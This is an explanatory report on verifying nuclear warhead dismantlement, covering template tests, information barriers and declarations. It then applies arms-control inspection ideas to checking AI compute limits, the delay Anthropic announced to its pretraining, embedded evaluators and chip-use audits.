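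As a remedy, the researchers propose that the host place plates of warhead materials, of secret thickness, between the beam source and the object. If the plates have thickness ΔD, an inspector who solves the equations finds only the sum D + ΔD. An answer of 12 millimetres would mean that the object contains no more than 12 millimetres of the isotope, and perhaps much less. The foil would then no longer need to be secret. The plates absorb photons and lengthen the measurement, so the researchers left them out of their experiment. The host must use the same plates for both objects, since changing them might make up for missing material.

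The plates do not protect the secrets of a host that cheats. They weaken the signals from the reference item and the hoax by the same proportion, so an inspector can still use their ratio to tell how much more of an isotope one object contains than the other. If the hoax contained none of the isotope, the inspector could estimate the amount in the real warhead. A mismatch in the Princeton test carries the same risk.

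The spectrum between the lines might also reveal information about the object. It mostly differed by about 2 per cent between objects measured on the same day. The researchers thought it contained little information about the object, but called a full analysis a vital next step. They also suggested electronics that would record only one line per isotope. This would remove both worries but would add a small information barrier that the two sides would have to trust.

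Each added angle gives the inspector more information, which creates a further risk. Fichtlscherer and colleagues developed a way to reconstruct an object from a limited number of noisy single-pixel readings, and applied it to objects with rotational symmetry. Their calculation leaves out the foil, so it does not break the MIT test, but it does show why the number of angles matters. Vavrek and colleagues proposed using a new foil for each angle, so that every reading adds a new unknown for the inspector.

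### Neutrons in place of photons

In 2018 Danagoulian and his student Jake Hecla proposed a version that uses slow neutrons, with energies of 1 to 10 electronvolts. Uranium and plutonium isotopes also absorb these at particular energies. Faster neutrons arrive earlier, so detectors can measure the gaps at those energies by timing the neutrons' flight, without a foil.

*Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) describes a test of the pit alone. The host would take apart the candidate and the reference warhead in a closed area and put each pit in a marked box. The inspectors would check the other boxes with a Geiger counter to confirm that they held nothing radioactive. Shielding could defeat that check, as in the British and American exercises.

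To hide the shape of the pit, the host adds a mask that is thick where the pit is thin and thin where it is thick. Every neutron then crosses the same total thickness. For a hollow sphere, the thickness of the mask at distance y from the centre line is

d = D − 2 [√(r₀² − y²) − √(r₁² − y²)]

where D is the total thickness, r₀ and r₁ are the outer and inner radii of the sphere, and y is less than r₁. If the wall of the sphere were 1 centimetre thick and D were 5 centimetres, the beam would cross 2 centimetres of pit at the centre, so the mask there would be 3 centimetres thick. The mask does the same job as the preloaded bubbles in Princeton's test, but in metal.

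In simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to tell weapons plutonium from reactor plutonium containing 41 per cent plutonium-239, with a confidence of five standard deviations. Hecla and Danagoulian calculated that MIT's research reactor could supply that many in a fraction of a second and a compact accelerator in about 12 seconds. With the same number of neutrons, the image of a pit and its mask was indistinguishable from that of a flat plate.

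The host hides the pit's isotopic composition by adding a plate of plutonium whose own composition is secret. In the simulations, the pit and mask together were 5 centimetres thick and the plate was 2 centimetres thick. A pit and mask with 93 per cent plutonium-239 and a plate with 41 per cent average (5 × 93 + 2 × 41) / 7, or 78 per cent. A pit and mask with 70 per cent and a plate with 98 per cent also average 78 per cent. Both combinations produced the same simulated spectrum, so an inspector could conclude only that the pit had between 70 and 93 per cent plutonium-239. A thicker plate would widen that range.

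Hecla and Danagoulian called this a zero-knowledge proof. It meets the cryptographers' definition only if the inspector is allowed to know the total thickness and average composition, since the inspector would need both to produce the results alone. They argue that this knowledge would be useless, because the host can choose a mask that puts the upper limit on the mass far above what a weapon needs. Fichtlscherer and colleagues, whose test uses no mask, raise the more practical objection that masks do not tolerate misalignment well. A pit slightly out of place could reveal its edges, as in the Princeton test.

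### The 2019 neutron experiment

Engel and Danagoulian (2019) described Danagoulian's next design in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. It replaced the mask with a flat filter of secret composition and used a single non-imaging detector. They tested it at the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, where an accelerator produced 25 short bursts of neutrons a second. A neutron of 50 electronvolts took about 150 microseconds to travel the 15 metres to the detector, and one of 1 electronvolt took about 1,060.

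Molybdenum stood in for plutonium-239 and tungsten for plutonium-240. The reference item was a cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 of tungsten, to imitate the 90 per cent purity of weapons plutonium. Two hoax cylinders had the wrong proportions. A third hoax was a rectangular block with the same layers as the reference item, so it looked the same from the front. The researchers used a different filter for each angle but kept the same one in place while comparing two objects. Each measurement took about five minutes.

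They compared the spectra with a chi-squared test, in which two matching objects should score about 1,200.

| Object | Angle | χ² | Expected for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half molybdenum, half tungsten | 0° | 5,491 | 1,198 | Rejected |
| 10% molybdenum, 90% tungsten | 0° | 10,957 | 1,175 | Rejected |
| Block with the right layers | 0° | 1,196 | 1,216 | Passed |
| | 45° | 1,532 | 1,225 | Rejected |
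| | 90° | 1,823 | 1,245 | Rejected |
| Genuine cylinder | 0° | 1,140 | 1,218 | Passed |
| | 45° | 1,124 | 1,224 | Passed |
| | 90° | 1,234 | 1,245 | Passed |

The block shows why inspectors need to measure from more than one angle. The genuine cylinder passed even though the researchers had removed it and the filters between measurements and, in one case, restarted the accelerator. This is good evidence that the equipment was stable, but it does not show how the test would treat two real pits with small manufacturing differences. Based on modelling, Engel and Danagoulian expected that differences of less than a millimetre, or less than ten years in age, would not cause false alarms. They acknowledged that only people with classified information could determine whether manufacturing differences would be a problem.

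The false cylinders also had very different proportions from the reference item, so they were fairly easy to reject. Simulations suggested that pairs of five-minute measurements could also detect a real pit of reactor plutonium. Rotation is less useful for a sphere, which looks the same from every side, so Engel and Danagoulian recommended moving the object by random distances as well.

The MIT researchers did not claim that their method was zero-knowledge. An inspector can still learn the combined contents of the pit and filter, which sets an upper limit for the pit. They calculated that with 1.8 kilograms of weapons plutonium in the filter, the inspector could not rule out any pit mass from zero to well above the amount needed for a chain reaction. If a line in the spectrum might reveal an unexpected element in the pit, the host could put samples of every such element in the filter so that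 the inspector would not know which lines came from the weapon.

For the equipment, the MIT researchers proposed random selection with the roles reversed. The inspectors would supply n copies, and the host would take apart all but two, leaving those for the parties to use. If the inspectors had tampered with two copies, the chance that the host left exactly those two unopened would be 2 / [n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent with ten copies. A single altered copy among ten would escape being taken apart 20 per cent of the time, but it would record only masked data.

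The main drawback is that slow neutrons hardly penetrate explosives. Engel and Danagoulian estimated that the explosive in one published model would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. The host would therefore have to remove the pit first, and inspectors would have to rely on the chain of custody during dismantlement. The photon test could in principle examine a complete warhead, but it takes longer and needs more elaborate equipment. Large accelerators are inconvenient at a weapons plant, so later researchers have worked on smaller neutron sources. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites measurements of nuclear material made with a portable system intended for arms control.

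### A neural network that reads encrypted data

In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023), Turturica and Iancu, two researchers in Romania, proposed encrypting the measurements with mathematics instead of a foil. They used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a very simple version, Alice wants Bob to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds the secret numbers 100 and 200 to them and gives him 105 and 207. He returns 312, and she subtracts 300 to get 12. Real schemes allow much more complicated calculations.

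The calculation here is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It has two identical branches, one for the reference item and one for the candidate, and it scores how similar the two items are. Turturica and Iancu trained it on simulated fluorescence spectra of random layered objects and tested it on objects modelled on the Black Sea warhead. The full network, which used scans of each object at 900 points, was right 93.8 per cent of the time on unencrypted data.

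The encryption software could not handle a network of that size, so the MIT researchers ran a smaller one on the spectrum from a single point and a single detector. It classified all 34 test cases correctly without encryption and 93.4 per cent with it, because encryption adds noise to the calculation. The encrypted version accepted no hoaxes but rejected 22.5 per cent of the genuine items. From these figures, about ten of the 34 cases appear to have been genuine, so it wrongly rejected about two of them in a typical run. Running the test set took about 350 hours on a single processor thread. Faster computers and better software would help with both problems.

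A more basic weakness is that the detectors face the warhead directly, with no foil in between. They record the secret spectrum before the computer encrypts it, so the two sides have to trust the detector and its electronics, as they would with an ordinary information barrier. Turturica and Iancu assume that nobody has tampered with anything between the measurement and the analysis, and leave the handling of encryption keys for later work. They also assign the software to an independent authority, partly because a host with full access to the network could look for false spectra that it would wrongly accept. They think the host could not build an object that would produce most of these spectra.

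### A Chinese test without a reference item

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy proposed using a neural network to remove the need for a reference item. They object that inspectors cannot be sure a reference item is genuine, that it might leak secrets, and that it can check only warheads of its own design.

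In the MIT scheme, a weak neutron source causes fission in the uranium-235 of the inspected object. The fission neutrons pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60 per cent of which the host has plugged in a secret random pattern, and bubble detectors behind the wall count them. The wall scatters the neutrons, so the counts no longer show the object's shape. Because the share of plugged holes stays the same, the total signal still depends on how much uranium-235 the object contains. A neural network trained on simulated examples then determines whether there is enough for a weapon.

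The study used only simulations. The false warheads included one with its uranium-235 content cut from about 96 to 49 per cent and one with 4 kilograms of uranium removed. Both gave clearly weaker signals, but smaller diversions would be harder to detect. Lyu and colleagues also simulated loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. The network classified them as genuine, which the researchers present as evidence that the test does not reveal the design.

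It also means the test cannot tell a warhead from a pile of weapons uranium. In practice it is an attribute test for mass and enrichment, with the same weakness as the Trilateral Initiative's green lights. The overall signal may also help an inspector estimate the mass of uranium, which the host may want to hide.

The two sides would train the network together, using simulations based on data the host declares. Declaring more data would give the network better examples but reveal more of what the test is meant to protect. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that only the first step was complete. The study itself gives no error rates for the network.

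## What the inspection methods share and where they differ

In both chemical weapons inspections and nuclear warhead verification, the best evidence is secret. The table compares five attempts to solve this problem.

| | Challenge inspection | Trilateral Initiative | UK–Norway exercises | Princeton neutron test | MIT photon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checked | The site has no link to chemical weapons | The container holds more than a set mass of weapons plutonium | A declared bomb went through dismantlement and no material left unnoticed | The item matches a reference item | The item matches a reference item, including its isotopes |
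| What the host hides | Anything unrelated to the treaty | All the readings | The inside of the bomb and the work on it | The neutron image | The amount and arrangement of each isotope |
| What the inspector sees | Parts of the site, samples, some records | A green or red light for each attribute | Closed containers, the rooms before and after, a green or red light | Bubble counts close to an agreed total | Masked spectra |
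| Who controls the equipment | The inspectors, within negotiated limits | The host, with a spare copy planned for the IAEA to examine | The host | The host, but the inspector decides which detectors go with which item | The inspectors supply the detectors and the host supplies the foil |
| What the inspector has to trust | Information about where to look | The electronics | The seals, the electronics and the bomb's identity | The reference item | The reference item |
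| Furthest stage | Treaty law, practised only in exercises | Laboratory, with plutonium | Exercise, with a mock bomb | Laboratory, with metal cubes | Laboratory, with depleted uranium |

Testing of Sandia's rotating-mask detector has gone a little further than the Princeton and MIT tests, because its designers have tried it on weapon-like assemblies at the Pantex plant. The Chinese neural-network test exists only in simulation.

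### Presence and absence

In a challenge inspection, inspectors look for something the host says is not there, so a cheating host tries to disguise a weapon. In a warhead test, they examine an item the host says is genuine, so a cheating host tries to fake a weapon instead.

The two claims put different secrets at risk. If a box holds no warhead, a radiation reading of it reveals nothing about warheads, so inspectors can often use an ordinary detector and read the result themselves. They checked objects declared non-nuclear this way under New START. On 8 March 2023, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and several partners, including the Swiss army and Princeton University, extended the idea to a whole storage site in a mock inspection near Menzingen, Switzerland. UNIDIR's *Nuclear disarmament verification* describes the experiment as a test of practical procedures for showing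 that a site holds no nuclear weapons.

Confirming that something is absent reveals less of the host's secret information than confirming that it is present, but it is harder to do. Finding one shell filled with sarin is enough to show a violation, but finding nothing in one room doesn't clear the others, and shielding can hide what is in the room inspected. Inspectors at a dismantlement need to confirm both presence and absence, as they did in Norway.

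### Guarding a secret or never recording it

The information barriers of the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway project take a full measurement and then hide it, so the host will not want to give the machine back. The Princeton and MIT tests mask the sensitive information before the detector records anything. The host must still guard the preloaded detectors or the foil, which would help an inspector work out the warhead's design. But these are simple objects that the host prepared itself, and it does not have to make sure that no secrets remain in a computer's memory.

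The two approaches also differ in how much they reveal when an item fails the test. When a barrier measures a false or badly placed item, the inspector sees only a red light. In the physical tests, a mismatch can reveal how the item differs from the real one. A host that worries about its own mistakes might therefore prefer a barrier, while an inspector who distrusts the host's electronics would prefer physical masking.

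*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simpler option, a detector deliberately made too crude to pick up design details. It collects less sensitive information that needs protecting, but it is also easier to fool. The thresholds in attribute tests involve the same trade-off.

### Duties and physical laws

A challenge inspection depends on the host's duty to cooperate, and inspectors report any refusal, so the host's conduct becomes part of the evidence. A physical test, such as a neutron measurement, requires less goodwill during the measurement because the host's intentions don't affect how neutrons pass through steel.

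An inspection still requires goodwill before and after. The host has to deliver the item and let the inspectors into the building, and the two governments have to decide how to respond to a failed test. Goodwill also mattered to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and set up on-site inspections and a joint commission for complaints. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the commission could not resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the parties' failure to make full use of the commission, and advise raising such complaints early and in private. A warhead treaty would need a similar body, if only because genuine warheads will sometimes fail a test.

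### Finding a first genuine warhead

A template test is only as good as its reference item, since a fake reference item lets every identical fake pass.

Vavrek and colleagues suggest that inspectors make an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site and pick a random warhead from a missile on active duty, so they could pick a fake only if it were already in service. If a tenth of the host's deployed warheads of one type were fakes, three picked at random would all be fakes only about one time in a thousand. A mix of real and fake warheads would show up as a mismatch when inspectors compared the three.

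The inspectors would still have to trust that nobody swapped the warhead before they arrived or on its way to the test, so they would again need the seals and cameras used in the dismantlement exercises. They would also need reason to believe that the missile was in service. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a complete solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile, and they leave the question open. Some of the evidence that would authenticate the reference item is therefore also secret.

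Random choice is less convincing for weapons that are not mounted on missiles. According to GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by the US Congress's auditors, bombers typically carry no nuclear weapons until they are needed. The report also cites a US estimate that Russia has up to 2,000 shorter-range weapons. Such weapons are usually stored in peacetime. A host could put fakes in a bunker without taking any missiles out of service, so a warhead from storage is weaker evidence than one from a silo.

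Heireng and Enger would avoid the problem by changing the claim. If a state permanently gives up enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, it can build one weapon fewer, whatever shape the material was in. Inspectors then need only an attribute test. But a state with spare plutonium could hand that over and keep its warheads, so the change works only if the two sides also limit the total amount of material.

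Pavel Podvig, a researcher who has worked on several UNIDIR studies, has designed a scheme that does not require inspectors to identify warheads. According to *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), a list of such studies, the host would move its weapons and all dismantlement work into a closed part of its nuclear complex and declare only the total amount of fissile material inside. Inspectors would measure the material as it came out in unclassified form. If the host declared 10 tonnes and only 9 had come out by the time the area was empty, the inspectors would know that a tonne was missing. But they would have to guard the boundary throughout and might not discover a shortfall until the end. The scheme also depends on the host having put all its weapons inside.

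### Warheads nobody declared

Suppose Torland, the imaginary host in the UK–Norway exercise, had 12 bombs but declared only 10. Inspectors could test all 10 with a perfect instrument and follow each one through dismantlement without discovering the other two. Random selection would not help, because they could choose only from Torland's list.

Mayhew and colleagues distinguish between a declaration's correctness, meaning that what it lists is accurate, and its completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. (Completeness means something different when applied to a test.) All the warhead tests check correctness. Incomplete declarations matter more as arsenals shrink, and once both sides have promised to have no warheads, even two hidden ones could have strategic consequences.

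The best example of inspectors checking completeness is South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons programme and then had to convince others that nothing remained. It gave the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", and the agency reconstructed the programme's history, which depended more on access and information than on sophisticated instruments. South Africa wanted to be believed, but a state that still relied on its weapons would be unlikely to open its sites and records so widely.

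Satellites are less useful for verifying warheads than they were for verifying missiles. GAO notes that warheads are much smaller than the missiles that carry them, and that many of Russia's shorter-range missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The United States and Russia together also have thousands of long-range warheads in storage.

Two proposals would track warheads without measuring them. Under New Court and the Warhead Passport, each side would declare its warheads, and seals and sensors would show that none left the agreed sites. The Passport, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, would record each warhead's data as a hash, a code that lets the other side check the data later without revealing them. Neither scheme shows that a tagged object is a warhead. Mayhew and colleagues report that supporters rely on deterrence, because a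 cheat would have to fake a pattern of sites and movements that the other side already partly knows from its own intelligence. Tracking would also make a hidden stock riskier to keep, since a single warhead found outside the system would prove a violation without a count of the rest.

Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed "deferred verification" in 2017. States would make binding declarations of all their fissile material, including the material in weapons, but inspectors would verify the weapons material only as the states eliminated it. A state that made a false declaration would then have to maintain the lie for decades.

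### The International Partnership and the UN's experts

The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in 2014. More than 25 countries, some with nuclear weapons and some without, have taken part. The Partnership set out 14 steps, from removing a warhead from its missile to disposing of its parts, and concentrated first on the five that take place inside the dismantlement plant.

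On 27 June 2017 its members talked through those five steps in a one-day exercise (Dunn 2017, *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*). They concluded that inspectors could verify dismantlement without learning secrets, although tough challenges remained. They judged information barriers essential but not yet workable, and made templates a priority for further study. They expected plutonium measurements to give more confidence than uranium measurements, and found it harder still to confirm that a container held explosives.

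The members accepted that some uncertainty was unavoidable and expected confidence to come from many checks that support one another. If four independent checks each had an even chance of catching a diversion, all four would miss it about 6 per cent of the time. But the checks may not be independent. If the host supplies both the seals and the cameras, one well-planned deception could defeat both.

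The exercise is weak evidence about inspections with a hostile host. The organisers told the members to assume that the host cooperated fully and that the inspectors already had authenticated equipment, which removed two of the hardest problems. They also assumed 14 working days per weapon, so one dismantlement line would need more than five years for 100 weapons.

Work at the United Nations is at an earlier stage. Brazil and Norway developed a proposal for a standing group of scientific and technical experts. The proposal followed nearly two decades of scientific work on the subject, according to *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The General Assembly began setting up the group in 2024, and Mayhew and colleagues expect it to start work in 2027. UNIDIR has a separate Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament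 Verification, which will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to its *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

### Why no treaty has used a warhead test

Governments have had prototypes of information barriers for more than 25 years and laboratory versions of the physical tests for about ten, but no treaty has used either.

One explanation is that the instruments are not ready. GAO reported in September 2023 that devices for measuring a weapon's radiation signature might need another five to ten years of development, whereas the tools for a treaty like New START were largely proven. The Partnership's members noted in 2017 that nobody had validated the measurement options outside the laboratory. Zero-knowledge tests are also complex to deploy and unfamiliar to negotiators, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

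The other explanation is that no government has needed them. Earlier treaties were meant to prevent a surprise first strike, and a warhead in storage cannot be used in one. Cost also pushed governments towards lighter inspections. Mayhew and colleagues give it as the main reason the United States and Russia replaced START in 2009–10 instead of extending it. American officials told GAO that a successor to New START would probably use similar measures again. Hibbs (2024), in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, observes that no nuclear disarmament is under way and that nuclear-armed states do not consider it a priority. He attributes the continuing research partly to decisions governments made more than a decade ago, when Europe's situation was different.

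The history of nuclear test bans suggests that politics matters more than instruments. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections each would accept, so they left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Negotiators completed a full ban in 1996, with a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Much of that network now works, but the treaty has still not entered into force. The Trilateral Initiative also ended for lack of political support, although the parties would soon have had to face the unsolved problem of authenticating the equipment.

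Doubts about verification technology and weak demand for it reinforce each other. Governments have little reason to pay for years of development when no treaty is in prospect, and a government that dislikes a limit can say that it is impossible to verify, as the United States said of naval cruise missiles in the 1980s. This cycle is the best argument for continuing the research when arms control is going badly. The European Leadership Network's *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* considers whether such work distracts from the duty to disarm, and concludes that disarmament cannot eventually progress without it.

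In a 2025 report for UNIDIR, Tamara Patton and Podvig suggest that states could use "demonstrative verification" without waiting for a treaty. A state would prove its own compliance to an international audience with a published protocol, open data and possibly independent observers. This could work for a promise to keep certain weapons off its bases. It would be less convincing for warheads, because the tests depend heavily on the inspector making choices the host can't predict. A host running its own demonstration could make those choices itself unless it let the observers make them.

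The state of the instruments has mattered little so far because there has been a lack of demand for them. That would change if Russia and China accepted the United States' current aim of an agreement covering all nuclear weapons. GAO estimates that the instruments would be ready between about 2028 and 2033 if somebody pays for the work. Mayhew and colleagues expect nuclear-armed states to accept tracking more readily than measurement, so negotiators who reached a deal before the instruments were ready would probably start with tags and declarations.

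## Inspecting AI data centres under managed access

Most proposals for limiting AI development would send inspectors to data centres, where thousands of specialised chips train AI models and run them for customers. Inspectors could count the chips, much as they once counted missiles. But a chip looks the same whether it is running a model for a customer or training a forbidden one, so inspectors would also need to know how the owner was using it.

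### What an agreement might limit

Companies build a large model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as writing code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the size of the pretraining run as an imperfect proxy for risk, and many proposals start from that measure.

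*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to hold back AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would be strict enough to rule out a training run like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

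Other proposals limit what a company does with its models or chips. Amodei (2026), who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable, for example at 15 per cent.

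Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could keep improving a model through reinforcement learning without reaching the limit.

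| Limit | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Ban on very large training runs | No group of chips, in one building or several, did that much work on one model |
| Approval for medium-sized runs | Every run of that size is on the approved list |
| Cap on the share of computing used to improve AI | What the company used each hour of chip time for |
| Waiting period | Nobody used the new model to improve the next one |
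| Limit on pretraining loss | The company has no better model than the one it showed |
| Pause | No training took place anywhere |

Nearly all of these claims are that something did not happen. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the uneven burden of proof for such claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. Finding one forbidden run would prove a breach, but inspectors could confirm compliance only by accounting for every run.

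### What the owner would want to hide

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. At one byte each, a trillion weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model without paying to train it. One copy of the weights, like one sample of a biotechnology firm's microbe, contains the whole secret.

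Training methods need different protection from model weights. Nobody can memorise a trillion numbers from a screen, so a host can protect the weights fairly well by keeping inspectors' devices away from its machines, as the Norwegian hosts did when they took away phones and watches. But an inspector could remember a change to the training recipe, which might fit on one page. Covering a screen or a whiteboard may therefore matter more than covering a rack of chips.

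A host also holds its customers' data, which it may have no right to show anyone. It would want to hide its security arrangements too, though these are the easiest secret to give up because, unlike stolen weights, they can be changed after the visit.

### Checking a six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models (how reliably they act as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. No treaty or law required it, so it is a candidate for the "demonstrative verification" that Patton and Podvig suggested for states.

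An outside inspector would have to work through five questions.

1. What counts as starting? Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and a large experiment can look like the beginning of a real run. The two sides would need to agree on a size above which a run counts.
2. Which computers could the company have used? The inspector would need a list of every data centre, including any rented ones, and could compare it with contracts, invoices and electricity bills.
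3. What did those computers do between November and January? They would have been busy throughout, serving customers and running experiments, so a warm building and a high power bill would show nothing. The inspector would need records of individual jobs, and the code and data behind the larger ones would reveal training methods.
4. Was there a delay at all? Under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Only plans made before the announcement, such as schedules and chip reservations, could settle this.
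5. Did the January run start from nothing? A company could train a model in secret and present it as new. The inspector would want to test the earliest saved copies, which should perform as badly as an untrained model.

Another part of the announcement is easier to check. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects including alignment. An inspector could confirm this from staff records and interviews, without access to the model weights. This would be indirect evidence of a delay, because a training run can continue after people change teams.

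The fourth question is the hardest because it concerns what the company would otherwise have done. Arms inspectors rarely face such a question, because a treaty limits what a state has or does regardless of what the state had planned. A law that set a start date for training would make the question unnecessary.

The delay may also not be worth so much effort. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this model-based estimate is slightly too low. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can make a company fall behind its competitors without slowing the field much.

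### Evaluators with employees' access

The people best placed to answer the five questions may already be inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

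Inspectors who see a data centre's secrets but report only their judgement act as a human information barrier. British officials rejected such "privileged inspectors" for warheads, but a company is freer to accept the risk of a leak because most of the secrets are its own.

Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and question staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The company acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which makes the inspector a business partner of the company it inspects.

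Access also varies between companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell short of the employee level that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify particular claims by developers, and warns that they may achieve little without access, resources and influence over decisions. A dated claim about one training run would suit this approach well. But the host chooses these evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. A rival company might accept their word, but a foreign government would have little reason to, just as an arms inspector has little reason to trust a seal that only the host has examined.

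### Auditing the use of chips

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants companies to publish regular accounts of how they use their chips, and independent auditors to check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor must confirm both that the company used the computing the auditor can see as it reported, and that the company has no other computing out of the auditor's sight. Arms inspectors call these the correctness and the completeness of a declaration.

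Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the accounts in more detail. The company logs every job with the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. It then sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 66 per cent of its computing to develop more capable AI if it is not slowing down, and 20 per cent if it is. The log includes the text of customers' conversations only if the company keeps it, which makes the most private use the hardest to audit.

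They would also have the company describe about 30 of the projects it has classed as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the computing each one used. If 10 per cent of that computing were going to forbidden work, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 96 per cent of the time. If it were 2 per cent, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. The same calculation applies to random selective access, but here the host writes the descriptions, so an auditor would have to check that they are accurate. Many projects also make AI both safer and more capable, so the two sides could disagree honestly about how to class them.

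Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That might be tolerable for a cap on the share of computing, but it would be far too large for a ban on training runs above a fixed size. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has about 100 million chip-hours in six weeks. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half its top speed, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of those hours, because the remaining 0.3 per cent would be enough to train a model at the limit of 10²⁴ operations.

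### What arms control would add

A company's own auditors would not satisfy a rival government. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would not trust each other, and their draft supports each country's efforts to check on the other. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, by contrast, the inspectors must not come from the accusing or the accused state.

Their draft would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same speed as before, they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft's methods for finding hidden chips include tip-offs, intelligence, records of sales and power use, and challenge inspections, which the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for undeclared sites. At declared sites, inspectors would have continuous physical access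 to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls for them.

Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that many of the best technical verification methods are not ready, but that greater access can often take their place. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the few factories that make them to searching for secret data centres, partly because many small data centres may be able to train a model together.

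Relying on access in place of technology puts the host's secrets at risk, because each extra hour an inspector spends in the building makes it more likely that a method or a security weakness will leak. It also assumes that governments want an agreement badly enough to let foreign officials in. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* separates methods that need the suspected state's approval from satellites and other means that need little or no access. A challenge inspection is supposed to remove the need for approval, but no state has ever requested one.

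Interviews and whistleblowers can provide evidence that inspecting buildings cannot. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection among its verification mechanisms. If 100 people knew of a secret training run and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 63 per cent. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and a state running a secret programme would choose loyal staff and threaten them. These methods will also become less effective if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a secret programme.

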